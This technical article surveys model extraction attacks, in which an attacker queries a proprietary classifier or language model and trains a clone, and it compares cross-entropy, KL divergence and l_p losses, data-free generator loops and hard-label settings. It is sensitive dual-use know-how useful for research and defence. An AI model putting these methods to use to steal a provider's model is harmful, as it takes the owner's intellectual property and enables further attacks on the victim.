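# Cross-entropy or l_p distance: the loss used to train a clone in model extraction

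## How a clone is trained and which losses are compared

Model extraction, or model stealing, is an attack on a machine learning model that its owner offers as a service. The attacker cannot inspect the weights or training data of this model, the victim, but can send it inputs and read its outputs. With enough of these input-output pairs, the attacker can train a clone that behaves much like the victim. The victim is also called the "target", and the clone the "student", "substitute" or "knockoff". The attacker trains the clone by gradient descent, which adjusts its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the clone's output is from the victim's on a given input.

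Attackers mostly choose the loss from two families. One is cross-entropy and the closely related Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which use logarithms of probabilities. The other is the l_p distances, which add up the differences between two lists of numbers, class by class. The evidence on the choice comes mostly from image classifiers because attackers have studied them most. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) found 97 papers on stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of which attack image classifiers. The rest cover text, graphs, recommender systems and other fields.

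### From query to clone

The attacker sends the victim an input x, such as an image, and records the answer y. After repeating this to build a data set of pairs, the attacker trains the clone on them as if every y were the correct answer. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, described the attacker's whole contact with the victim as "image in, predictions out". The method has hardly changed since, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still describes the standard setting as querying the victim on an auxiliary data set, collecting the probabilities and training on them.

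A trained clone is tested for accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the clone gives the right answer, and fidelity is the share on which it gives the victim's answer, right or wrong. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *High-Fidelity Extraction of Neural Network Models* that the two conflict whenever the victim is imperfect. If the victim labels a photograph of a wolf "dog", a clone that gives the same answer gains fidelity but loses accuracy. A thief who wants to sell a competing service cares about accuracy, while an attacker who wants to use the clone to prepare further attacks on the victim cares more about fidelity.

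Accuracy and fidelity depend only on the top class, but most of the losses below depend on the full output, so a clone can lower its loss substantially without changing any of its predicted classes. The values of two different losses also have no common scale. To compare losses fairly, one therefore trains a clone with each and measures the clones' accuracy or fidelity.

### What the victim returns

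A classifier with K classes first computes K real numbers, the logits, one for each class. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities. Writing v_i for the victim's logit on class i and V_i for its probability, softmax is

V_i = exp(v_i) / Σ_j exp(v_j)

so that every V_i is positive and they sum to 1. The clone has logits c_i and probabilities C_i in the same way.

If a victim model assigns an image the probabilities (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) over three classes, that full vector is a soft label. Some services return only the top class, here class 1, which is a hard label. For training, the attacker usually writes it as the vector (1, 0, 0). Fewer services return logits, which are easy to confuse with probabilities. Oliynyk and colleagues group soft labels and logits into one category of output.

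Logits and probabilities have to be distinguished when choosing a loss, because adding the same constant to all logits leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013) gives the example of a model that computes the logits (10, 20, 30) for one input and (−10, 0, 10) for another, which produce identical probabilities. An attacker who sees only probabilities can take their logarithms and subtract the mean over the classes to get logits that sum to zero, but cannot recover the constant.

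Temperature, another setting that recurs in this literature, is a number T that divides the logits before softmax. Values above 1 flatten the resulting probabilities. At T = 2, the soft label (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) becomes roughly (0.70, 0.22, 0.07), so the two unlikely classes count for more.

Temperature and most of the candidate losses come from knowledge distillation, in which the owner of a large model (the teacher) trains a usually smaller model (the student) on its outputs. The owner has the teacher's logits and normally its training data, while an attacker typically has neither. This is one reason that results from distillation may not hold for extraction.

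### Where the queries come from

*D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defences, reports that because the victim's training data are proprietary, attackers use surrogate data, which they collect elsewhere, or queries generated by a model. For instance, the Knockoff Nets attack draws its queries from ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, according to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019).

A clone's accuracy depends heavily on how closely the queries match the victim's training data. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, attacked a victim that classified CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 95.5% accuracy. They capped the attacker at 50,000 distinct queries and trained every clone with KL divergence, trying several temperatures. Queries from CIFAR-10 gave a clone with 95.2% accuracy, and the related set CIFAR-100 gave 93.5%. Photographs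 of house numbers (the SVHN set) gave 66.6%, handwritten digits 37.2%, and random noise 10.0%, which is chance. A victim that classified house numbers was far easier to clone, and noise alone gave 84.1%. The loss was the same in all of these runs, so changing the queries alone can change accuracy by 85 points, and two losses are only comparable on the same source of queries.

Data-free extraction does without real inputs. A second neural network, the generator, makes the queries, and it trains alongside the clone in an alternating loop:

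1. The attacker draws a vector of random noise z and feeds it to the generator G, which turns it into an input x = G(z).
2. Holding the clone fixed, the attacker adjusts the generator so that the loss between victim and clone on x goes up.
3. Holding the generator fixed, the attacker draws fresh noise, sends the resulting inputs to the victim, and adjusts the clone so that the loss goes down.
4. The attacker goes back to the start, until the query budget runs out.

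In one line, with L for the loss and E_z for the average over the noise:

min over C, max over G: E_z [ L( V(G(z)), C(G(z)) ) ]

The generator increasingly produces inputs on which the clone and victim disagree, and the clone learns to match the victim's outputs on them. These inputs need not look like anything recognizable. Truong and colleagues saw no resemblance between the images their generator produced late in training and the photographs used to train the victim.

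Steps 2 and 3 make different demands on the attacker. The victim's answers do not depend on the clone's weights, so step 3 needs the answers and nothing more. Step 2 needs to know how the victim's output would change if the input changed, and the attacker cannot compute that derivative for a model behind an interface. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, estimated it with extra queries: nudge the input in a random direction, query again, and see how the loss moves. They did this for the 3,072 numbers that make up a CIFAR-10 image and not for the generator's millions of weights, which would have cost far too many queries. The expense is still considerable. With m random directions per estimate, and n_G generator updates for every n_C clone updates, the share of queries that directly trains the clone is

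n_C / (n_C + (m + 1) n_G)

Truong and colleagues used five clone updates to one generator update, which puts the share at 71% for one direction and 31% for ten.

A newer form of the loop avoids the estimate. The attacker trains two or more clones and adjusts the generator to increase their disagreement, because if the clones differ on an input, at least one of them must differ from the victim. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) uses this method with hard labels and a cross-entropy loss for the clones. It also reports that the clone's accuracy swings during training because every generator update shifts the data. In a run of an earlier attack on CIFAR-10, the clone's accuracy was 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. An attacker without test data cannot tell when the clone is most accurate. If two losses are compared only once,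 at the end of a run, a gap of a few points may therefore mostly reflect when the run stopped.

Data-free extraction began with images, but according to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), it is no longer limited to them.

### The losses written out

For one input x, with sums over the K classes and natural logarithms, the candidates are:

- Cross-entropy: CE = − Σ_i V_i log C_i
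- KL divergence: KL = Σ_i V_i log (V_i / C_i)
- l_1 on probabilities: Σ_i |V_i − C_i|
- l_2 on probabilities: the square root of Σ_i (V_i − C_i)²
- l_1 on logits: Σ_i |v_i − c_i|
- l_2 on logits: the square root of Σ_i (v_i − c_i)²

The last four are cases of the l_p distance, which is the p-th root of the summed p-th powers of the absolute differences. Papers often divide l_1 by K and call the result mean absolute error (MAE). They mostly use l_2 without the root, which becomes mean squared error (MSE) when averaged over the classes. Dividing by K only rescales the gradient. Dropping the root has a larger effect, because the gradient of a squared difference shrinks as the difference shrinks.

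Cross-entropy and KL divergence look like rivals in this list, but they are nearly the same thing. Splitting the logarithm in the KL formula gives

KL = Σ_i V_i log V_i − Σ_i V_i log C_i

The second part is the cross-entropy. The first is minus the victim's entropy H(V) = − Σ_i V_i log V_i, a measure of how evenly the victim spreads its probability. Hence

CE = KL + H(V)

Cross-entropy and KL divergence differ only by H(V), the entropy of the victim's output. That output is fixed while the attacker updates the clone, so H(V) is constant, and the two losses have the same gradient and train the same clone. With hard labels, H(V) is zero and the two losses are equal.

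This no longer holds in the generator's step, because the generator changes x, and the victim's answer and H(V) change with it. Cross-entropy is the KL divergence plus H(V), so the generator can raise it by finding inputs where the victim is uncertain, even if the clone has nothing left to learn from them. If victim and clone both answer (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the KL divergence is 0, but the cross-entropy is log 3, about 1.10, which is higher than on many inputs where the two models disagree. Kariyappa and colleagues used the negative KL divergence as their generator's loss, which does not reward the victim's uncertainty. When the generator is trained only on disagreement among several clones, its loss does not include the victim's entropy.

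Hard labels also rule out an l_p distance on recovered logits, because recovering logits from a label such as (1, 0, 0) would require the logarithm of zero. The attack in *CaBaGe* (2024) uses cross-entropy when the victim returns hard labels and MSE on recovered logits when it returns soft labels.

### One victim, two clones

Take again the victim's answer (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), and a clone that answers (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). The clone has the top class exactly right and spreads the remaining tenth differently. Its KL divergence from the victim is

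0.90 log 1 + 0.09 log 1.8 + 0.01 log 0.2 = 0 + 0.053 − 0.016 = 0.037

The l_1 distance on probabilities is 0 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. To compute the distance on logits, we take the logarithms of the probabilities and subtract the mean from each vector. The victim's logits are then (2.267, −0.035, −2.232) and the clone's are (1.927, −0.963, −0.963). They differ by 0.34, 0.93 and 1.27, so the l_1 distance is about 2.54. Class 3, to which the victim assigns a probability of only 0.01, accounts for half of this distance. Class 1 also contributes, even though both models assign it 0.90, because the subtracted mean depends on all the classes.

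A second clone outputs (0.80, 0.18, 0.02). It gives the top class a lower probability but keeps the victim's ratio between the two unlikely classes.

| Loss | Clone (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | Clone (0.80, 0.18, 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.394 | 0.394 |
| KL divergence | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| l_1 on probabilities | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| l_2 on probabilities | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| l_1 on mean-centred logits | 2.54 | 1.08 |
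| l_2 on mean-centred logits | 1.61 | 0.66 |

The two clones have the same KL divergence to three decimals. Under both l_1 and l_2, the first clone is clearly closer to the victim than the second when distance is measured on probabilities, but clearly further away when it is measured on logits. This constructed example has only three classes, but it shows that the choice between probabilities and logits can matter as much as the choice of p, or more.

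Distillation experiments give some support for this. Ba and Caruana trained shallow networks to mimic deep ones and report that squared l_2 on logits worked better than either l_2 on probabilities or KL divergence. However, they had the teacher's true logits, which an attacker would have to recover.

"l_p distance" can refer to several losses, and authors do not always specify which one they use. Fang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation*, define their l_1 loss on a vector of "scores of different categories", which could mean either logits or probabilities. Truong and colleagues cite that paper for their choice of l_1 and say explicitly that they apply it to logits.

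## Which attacks use which loss

The victim's output limits which losses an attacker can use. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) lists 44 attacks on image classifiers and the output each one uses. Seventeen use only probabilities, fifteen use only labels, and ten have a version for each. One uses gradients, and the output used by the remaining attack is unclear. Data-free attacks use probabilities more often than the others do. Of the 14 attacks listed with artificial data, 11 use probabilities, compared with 16 of the other 30. In every paper that compared the two outputs, probabilities produced a better clone.

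The table has columns for the attacker's data, the architectures and the metrics, but none for the loss. The table of 47 papers in the later survey by Oliynyk and colleagues has none either. Readers have to find the loss in the attack papers themselves, because second-hand accounts can be wrong. *MISLEADER* (2025), which proposes a defence, describes DFME, the data-free attack of Truong and colleagues, as minimizing KL divergence. The DFME paper uses l_1 on recovered logits and tests KL divergence as an alternative. *MISLEADER*'s experiments used DFME's official code, so they may well have used l_1 anyway.

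The attack papers mostly agree on a loss when the victim returns labels, and disagree when it returns probabilities.

### When the victim returns only labels

With a hard label y, the cross-entropy reduces to −log C_y, where C_y is the clone's probability for that label. The l_1 distance on probabilities is 2(1 − C_y), because class y contributes 1 − C_y and the other classes together contribute the same amount. Both losses fall as C_y rises, so either can train a clone on hard labels. Attackers use cross-entropy, probably because it is the usual loss for training a classifier on images with hard labels.

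Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, trained the clone this way in their attack DFMS-HL. The harder problem was the generator. To estimate how the victim's output changes with the input, an attacker has to see small changes in the probabilities, and a small nudge to an image usually leaves its top label the same. Sanyal and colleagues therefore took the victim out of the generator's loss altogether. One part of their loss comes from a discriminator, a third network that learns to tell generated images from a set of proxy images, and the generator does better the more often it fools the discriminator. The proxy images can be photographs of unrelated things, or even computer drawings of random shapes on a plain background. The other part is a class-diversity loss,

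Σ_j α_j log α_j

where α_j is the clone's average probability for class j over a batch. This sum is lowest when the batch covers all classes equally. Sanyal and colleagues credit it with about six points of accuracy, and they explain that a clone learns rare classes badly from hard labels if the generator seldom produces them. Neither part compares the clone with the victim, so in DFMS-HL the question of cross-entropy or an l_p distance arises only for the clone.

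Later hard-label attacks kept the clone's loss and changed the generator's. *CaBaGe* trains several generators to find inputs on which the clones disagree, and keeps the class-diversity loss. The attacker does not know how many classes the victim has, so the clone gains outputs as new labels appear in the victim's answers, and the softmax in the cross-entropy covers only the classes found so far. MetaDFME, by Nguyen and colleagues, uses the same two terms in the generator's loss and adds a form of meta-learning so that the generated data shift less from one round to the next.

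A medical-imaging attack combines cross-entropy with KL divergence, although its victim returns only labels. Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, allow the attacker 5,000 queries, which is very few for this literature. Their method, QueryWise, first trains an "anchor" model on the labels that these queries return. It then trains the actual clone. For images that the attacker has sent to the victim, the loss is

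0.6 × cross-entropy with the victim's label + 0.4 × KL divergence from the anchor's probabilities

For the many images that the attacker never sent, the loss consists of KL divergences from the anchor and from a "teacher", whose weights are a running average of the clone's own. All the soft labels come from the attacker's own models, since the victim provides only hard labels. QueryWise therefore provides no evidence that KL divergence is a good way to use a victim's probabilities.

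Raj and colleagues argue that the victim's hard labels may mean little on images unlike its training data, and that soft labels help the clone relate such images to one another. In an attack on a gallbladder cancer detector, with queries chosen by the existing k-Center method, the clone reached 80.33% fidelity, compared with 68.85% for the anchor. The difference in accuracy was smaller, with 72.95% for the clone and 71.31% for the anchor. These percentages fit a test set of 122 images, in which case the clone classified two more images correctly than the anchor. The clone also learned from images that the anchor never used, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the KL terms.

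*DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) also assumes a victim that returns only its top class. It replaces the usual generator with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator whose weights stay fixed, and searches that generator's input space for images on which the victim's output has high entropy. As written, this search cannot work with hard labels, because their entropy is always zero, so the experiments must have used either another measure of uncertainty or the victim's probabilities. The algorithm's last step is to train the clone on the collected answers. No loss is specified for that step, though cross-entropy is the obvious candidate.

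### When the victim returns probabilities

The oldest practice is to apply cross-entropy or KL divergence directly to the victim's probabilities. Orekondy and colleagues used cross-entropy in Knockoff Nets, and Kariyappa and colleagues used KL divergence in MAZE. The two losses have the same gradient for the clone, so it learns the same thing from an answer in both attacks, which differ in where their queries come from. Kariyappa and colleagues took the generator's loss from earlier work on data-free distillation and gave no separate reason for the clone's loss.

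Truong and colleagues departed from this practice in the same year with DFME, where the clone and the generator share the l_1 distance on recovered logits as their loss. They justify this choice by arguing that the gradient of the KL divergence vanishes as the clone approaches the victim, and that the generator learns badly when the gradient passing through it is close to zero. Their formal hypothesis concerns the gradient with respect to the image x, which only the generator's update needs. The argument is therefore mainly about the generator, and the clone has the same loss because the attack is a game over a single function.

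Later attacks adopted DFME's l_1 loss for the clone but did not use it to train the generator, which was the original reason for choosing it. Sanyal and colleagues adapted their attack to probabilities as DFMS-SL and trained the clone with l_1 "to utilize the soft labels". The generator still learned from the discriminator and the class-diversity loss. In *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained the generator on class diversity alone. They justify l_1 for the clone by citing the vanishing gradients in DFME, but in both of these attacks no gradient of the l_1 distance reaches the generator. If l_1 is better than KL divergence in these attacks, it must be better for training the clone itself, which is a different claim from the one about vanishing gradients.

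Liu and colleagues chose diversity because of an experiment with several query sets. They compared the clone's accuracy with how evenly the victim's predictions spread over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, measured by entropy. Photographs of celebrities gave an entropy of 1.05 nats and a clone with 18.4% accuracy, while CIFAR-100 gave 2.16 nats and 88.8%. They then compared their attack, DB-DFMS, with DFME and DFMS-SL, using the same l_1 loss for the clone and 20 million queries in each. The clone reached 88.5% accuracy with DB-DFMS, 86.9% with DFME and 89.6% with DFMS-SL. The rest of the attack therefore changed accuracy by almost three points, so a gap of that size between two whole attacks is weak evidence about their losses.

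The loss formula in the paper by Liu and colleagues is easy to misread as an l_1 distance between probabilities. It is written with V_i(x) and C_i(x), which elsewhere in the paper stand for the models' predictions. Liu and colleagues explain only in the text below the formula that the loss requires logits and how to recover them.

Unlike DFME, *DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023) trains the clone with cross-entropy, whether the victim returns probabilities or only labels. When the victim returns probabilities, DisGUIDE computes the loss on the full vector "to enable faster learning". That is a reason to prefer soft labels to hard ones, but it is irrelevant to the choice between cross-entropy and l_1. The generator's loss does include an l_1 distance. It combines class diversity with the standard deviation between the probabilities of two clones. For two numbers a and b, the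 standard deviation is |a − b|/2, so summing it over the classes gives half the l_1 distance between the clones' probabilities. DisGUIDE reported higher accuracy than DFME and DFMS-SL, but it also differed from them in its generator and reused old queries in training.

*CaBaGe* builds on DisGUIDE and has the same first author, Rosenthal, but its soft-label version replaces the cross-entropy with mean squared error on recovered logits. The passage on losses cites DFME for how to recover the logits but doesn't explain why the differences are squared. The printed formula has a minus sign in front of the squared error, presumably a misprint, since minimizing it as printed would drive the clone away from the victim.

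A further detail of this formula concerns the clone's logits. The recovered logits of the victim sum to zero, but *CaBaGe* compares them with the clone's raw logits, which need not. Let m be the mean of the clone's logits over the K classes, and write ṽ_i for the victim's recovered logits. Then

Σ_i (ṽ_i − c_i)² = Σ_i (ṽ_i − (c_i − m))² + K m²

The first term on the right compares the two models after centring both. The second penalizes the clone if its logits have a non-zero mean, so the loss can be positive even if the two models' probabilities are identical. Shifting all the clone's logits by the same amount can remove this penalty, so it probably does little harm.

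In *MEGEX*, Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara (2021) avoid the extra term by centring both sets of logits in their l_1 loss. They ran their attack with this loss and with KL divergence, each time using the same loss for the clone and the generator. Along with the class probabilities, their victim returns the gradient of each probability with respect to every pixel, as an explanation of its prediction. The attacker can then use the chain rule to compute the generator's update exactly, for any loss that is differentiable almost everywhere. For the same number of updates, the attack needs 6/7 of the queries of DFME and 3/8 of those of MAZE. MEGEX is useful for comparing losses because errors in estimating the gradient no longer affect the result.

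Whenever these attacks train the clone with an l_p distance, they compute it on recovered logits, not on probabilities.

| Attack | Year | Victim output | Clone loss | Generator loss | Reason given for the clone loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orekondy and colleagues, Knockoff Nets | 2019 | Probabilities or labels | Cross-entropy | No generator | Standard classification loss |
| Kariyappa and colleagues, MAZE | 2020 | Probabilities | KL divergence | Negative KL divergence | None separate from the generator's |
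| Truong and colleagues, DFME | 2020 | Probabilities | l_1 on recovered logits | Same distance, maximized | KL gradients vanish near the victim |
| Miura and colleagues, MEGEX | 2021 | Probabilities and gradients | KL divergence or l_1 on recovered logits | Same loss, maximized | For l_1, the vanishing gradients |
| Sanyal and colleagues, DFMS-HL | 2022 | Labels | Cross-entropy | Discriminator and class diversity | Victim's label serves as the correct answer |
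| Sanyal and colleagues, DFMS-SL | 2022 | Probabilities | l_1 on recovered logits | Discriminator and class diversity | To use soft labels, following DFME |
| Rosenthal and colleagues, DisGUIDE | 2023 | Probabilities or labels | Cross-entropy | Clone disagreement and class diversity | Suits classification |
| Liu and colleagues, DB-DFMS | 2024 | Probabilities | l_1 on recovered logits | Class diversity | Vanishing gradients, citing DFME |
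| *CaBaGe*, hard-label version | 2024 | Labels | Cross-entropy | Clone disagreement and class diversity | None with the formula |
| *CaBaGe*, soft-label version | 2024 | Probabilities | MSE on recovered logits | Clone disagreement and class diversity | None with the formula |
| Raj and colleagues, QueryWise | 2025 | Labels | Cross-entropy, plus KL divergence from the attacker's own models | No generator | Hard labels on unfamiliar images may mean little |
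| Nguyen and colleagues, MetaDFME | 2025 | Labels | Cross-entropy | Clone disagreement and class diversity | Attacker sees only labels |

### Victims that return no classes

Some victims have no classes over which to compute a cross-entropy. An encoder turns an image or a text into an embedding, a vector of real numbers that other software uses for search or as input to a classifier. These numbers can be negative and need not sum to one. A model that translates one image into another returns pixel values, and a model that predicts a price returns a single number. For such outputs, the direct choice of loss is a distance between the victim's numbers and the clone's, usually squared l_2 or l_1. The outputs have not passed through a softmax, so the attacker does not need to recover the values that went into one. An object detector returns both class scores and box coordinates, so its clone needs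 a loss for each.

Encoders also allow a contrastive loss, which compares embeddings across a batch of inputs. For inputs x_1 to x_N, a similarity function s and a temperature T, the loss for the i-th input is

− log [ exp(s(C(x_i), V(x_i)) / T) / Σ_j exp(s(C(x_i), V(x_j)) / T) ]

where C(x) and V(x) are now the embeddings from the clone and the victim. The loss is low when the clone's embedding of an input is closer to the victim's embedding of the same input than to the victim's embeddings of the others. It has the form of a cross-entropy with a hard label: the N inputs in the batch play the part of the classes, and input i is the correct one. The difference between the two families therefore persists for encoders, although the victim returns no probabilities.

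Squared l_2 trains the clone to reproduce the victim's output on each input separately. A contrastive loss also depends on the other inputs in the batch and penalizes a clone that places different inputs too close together. If s is the cosine similarity, the loss depends only on the direction of the embeddings, not their length. This suits applications that depend on which inputs lie near each other. It also resembles how many encoders are originally trained, by self-supervision without human labels. Thesia and Suthar name two attacks on encoders, StolenEncoder and Cont-Steal ("Cont" stands for "contrastive"), and say that both exploit self-supervised objectives to extract the victim's representations.

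### What services return and which losses remain

Papers disagree about what deployed services return. Sanyal and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most interfaces give only the top label, and Raj and colleagues likewise call hard labels the more realistic assumption for medical imaging. *Model-Guardian* (2025), a paper on defences, instead assumes that the victim returns its softmax probabilities, because these are friendlier to users. These claims serve to justify threat models and are weak evidence of what providers do. The near-even split among the 44 attacks is also weak evidence, since it reflects what researchers assumed. Miura and colleagues cite a specific service, Google Cloud, which in 2021 offered gradient-based explanations of a model's predictions.

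A provider can withdraw probabilities cheaply. Rosenthal and colleagues note that returning only the top label leaves the accuracy of the service unchanged, and *CaBaGe* calls this a trivial defence against attacks that rely on exact confidence values. It does take something from honest users, who can no longer see how sure the model is. Services can also stop halfway and return rounded scores, or scores for only the few most likely classes. Each of these outputs leaves a different set of losses open for training the clone:

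| Output | Cross-entropy or KL | l_p on probabilities | l_p on logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes, after recovery |
| Rounded probabilities | Yes | Yes | Only after replacing zeros |
| Top few log-probabilities | Yes, with the rest as one class | Yes, with the rest as one class | Only among the returned classes |
| Top label only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Generated text only | Yes, token by token | Yes, token by token | No |
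| Embedding | Only in contrastive form | No, but a distance on the embedding | No |

Rounding can turn a small probability into zero. Cross-entropy can still be computed, because a class with V_i = 0 adds nothing to the sum. To recover a logit, the attacker has to replace the zero with some small number, and the l_p distance depends on the number chosen.

If the victim returns only the top few probabilities, the attacker knows the total probability of the missing classes but not how it is divided among them. One solution is to merge the missing classes into one class in both models and compute the cross-entropy on the shortened list. For distances on logits, the attacker still has the exact differences between the logits of the returned classes, because log V_i − log V_j = v_i − v_j. For the missing classes, the attacker has only an upper limit, since none of them can be more likely than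 the last class on the list.

Attackers most often have to work without scores when the target is a language model. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, attacks in the text domain have moved from small text classifiers to large language models. A text classifier returns a class, like an image classifier, so the same losses apply. A generative language model produces text one token at a time, where each token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model computes a probability for every token, but an interface that returns only text reveals none of these probabilities. The attacker therefore sees a sequence of hard labels, each with the vocabulary as its set of classes.

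The usual loss for imitating such text is the cross-entropy on the tokens. If the victim answers a prompt x with the tokens y_1 to y_n, the loss is

− Σ_t log C(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the clone gives to the whole answer. It needs only the clone's own probability for each token that appears. It is also the loss with which language models learn from ordinary text, so the attacker can use standard training software without change.

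Cross-entropy has a further advantage over l_1 when the victim picks its tokens at random. Suppose the victim chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Over many answers to the same prompt, the average cross-entropy on the chosen tokens approaches

− 0.6 log C_1 − 0.4 log C_2

This is the cross-entropy with the victim's full soft label, although the attacker has never seen that label. It is lowest when the clone's probabilities are also 0.6 and 0.4. The l_1 distance to a hard label is 2(1 − C_y), and its average is 2(1 − 0.6 C_1 − 0.4 C_2). This average is 0.96 for a clone that matches the victim, but 0.80 for a clone that always gives the first token. Training with l_1 on sampled text would therefore teach the clone to always give the most likely token. Squared l_2 on probabilities does not have this fault, so the argument rules out l_1 but not every distance.

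A clone trained this way learns the distribution the service samples from. If the provider lowers the temperature or excludes unlikely tokens before sampling, the clone learns the narrower distribution.

Text has a practical advantage over scores when the victim and the clone split text into tokens differently, as two language models often do. The victim's probabilities then refer to a vocabulary that the clone does not have, so neither KL divergence nor an l_p distance can compare the two models' output vectors without some way of matching the vocabularies. An attacker who has only the text can split it into the clone's own tokens and compute the cross-entropy on those.

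## Theory: the gradients of each loss and the solution each one favours

Truong and colleagues justified l_1 with a claim about gradients that later attack papers repeated, and most of it can be settled with basic calculus. The chain rule splits the gradient used to update the clone into two factors, the derivative of the loss with respect to the clone's logits and the derivative of those logits with respect to the clone's weights. At a given state of the clone, only the first factor depends on the choice of loss, so the losses should be compared there. *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning* (2019), a paper on training with wrong labels, defines the weight of a training example as the length of this factor.

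### Gradients at the clone's logits

Softmax ties the classes together, so raising one logit lowers the probabilities of all the other classes. Writing 1[i=j] for a number that is 1 when i and j are the same class and 0 otherwise, its derivative is

∂C_i / ∂c_j = C_i (1[i=j] − C_j)

The derivative of the cross-entropy − Σ_i V_i log C_i with respect to the clone's logit c_j is then

− Σ_i (V_i / C_i) · C_i (1[i=j] − C_j) = C_j Σ_i V_i − V_j = C_j − V_j

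The last step holds because the victim's probabilities sum to 1. The gradient is the clone's probabilities minus the victim's. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) derive the same expression for KL divergence in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, a paper on distilling language models. The expressions match because the two losses differ by a constant.

Distances on logits have simpler gradients because they are computed without a softmax. The derivative of |v_j − c_j| with respect to c_j is +1 if the clone's logit is too high and −1 if it is too low. The derivative of the squared difference is 2(c_j − v_j).

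For distances on probabilities, let d_i = C_i − V_i be the difference on class i, and let s_i be its sign. The table applies each formula to the victim's output probabilities (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and the clone's (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), with both sets of logits centred.

| Loss | Derivative for logit c_j | Gradient in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy or KL | C_j − V_j | (0, −0.04, 0.04) |
| l_1 on logits | sign(c_j − v_j) | (−1, −1, 1) |
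| Squared l_2 on logits | 2(c_j − v_j) | (−0.68, −1.86, 2.54) |
| l_1 on probabilities | C_j (s_j − Σ_i C_i s_i) | (0, −0.05, 0.05) |
| Squared l_2 on probabilities | 2 C_j (d_j − Σ_i C_i d_i) | (0, −0.004, 0.004) |

(The absolute value has no derivative at zero. For class 1, where the two probabilities are equal, the table follows the usual convention and takes the sign to be 0.)

Gradient descent moves each logit against the sign of its derivative. With cross-entropy, the clone's logit for class 1 doesn't change, while the logit for class 2 rises a little and the logit for class 3 falls by the same amount. With l_1 on logits, the logits for classes 1 and 2 rise and the logit for class 3 falls, all at the same speed. This starts to raise the clone's probability for class 1, which was already correct at 0.90. If the logits could move freely at this speed, C_1 would rise to 0.92, then fall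 slightly below 0.90 before settling. The l_1 distance on logits shrinks steadily along this path, even though the probability for class 1, the class that matters most for accuracy, at first gets worse.

When the loss centres the clone's logits, as in MEGEX, backpropagating through the centring changes the gradient to (−0.67, −0.67, 1.33). This change adds the same number to every logit, so it doesn't affect the probabilities.

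The derivation assumes that Σ_i V_i = 1, which is false when a service returns only its top few probabilities and the attacker sets the others to zero. Anshumann and colleagues show that the derivative then becomes A · C_j − V_j, where A is the total probability of the returned classes. It is zero when the clone gives each returned class V_j / A and the missing classes nothing. If the victim returned only 0.90 and 0.09, the clone would be trained towards (0.909, 0.091, 0), which is slightly overconfident. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, A can be far below 1 and the error far larger. Merging the missing classes into one in both models fixes this. The derivative for each returned class is again C_j − V_j, and the correction for the missing classes is divided among them in proportion to the clone's own probabilities, since the attacker has no better information.

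### How softmax damps distances on probabilities

The gradients for distances on probabilities in the table are small, and the reason is the factor C_j. For any loss with derivatives g_i with respect to the clone's probabilities, the derivative at the logits is

C_j (g_j − Σ_i C_i g_i)

For l_1 with a hard label, *Active Negative Loss* (2024) derives g_i = −1 for the labelled class and +1 for every other class. The gradient with respect to the clone's probabilities therefore has the same size for every input. The softmax then multiplies each derivative by the clone's probability for that class, which shrinks it when the probability is low. Cross-entropy avoids this shrinkage because its derivative is −V_i / C_i, and the division by C_i cancels the factor.

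Truong and colleagues prove that the eigenvalues of the matrix of softmax derivatives all lie between 0 and 1, so the matrix never lengthens a gradient. Their proof also shows that the eigenvalues sum to 1 − Σ_i C_i². For a clone that outputs the probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), the sum is 0.185. No single eigenvalue can exceed the sum, so a gradient on these probabilities keeps at most 18.5% of its length when it reaches the logits.

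Relative to the cross-entropy gradient, the l_1 gradient is smallest where the clone is most wrong. Suppose the victim returns the label "class 3" and the clone gives that class a probability C_y of 0.01. Cross-entropy has a derivative of −0.99 with respect to that class's logit. The l_1 distance, 2(1 − C_y), has a derivative of −2 C_y (1 − C_y), or about −0.02, fifty times smaller. At C_y = 0.5 the two derivatives are equal. A clone trained with l_1 on probabilities therefore learns mostly from inputs it is undecided about, and hardly at all from those on which it confidently contradicts the victim.

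This behaviour is useful when training labels are unreliable. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the robustness of MAE to its smaller gradient on wrongly classified examples, whose labels may be corrupt. An attacker whose victim returns its true predictions wants a larger gradient on these examples, because the clone can learn most where the victim contradicts its confident predictions. Wilton and Ye (2023), in *Robust Loss Functions for Training Decision Trees with Noisy Labels*, also note that neural networks can take much longer to converge with such robust losses.

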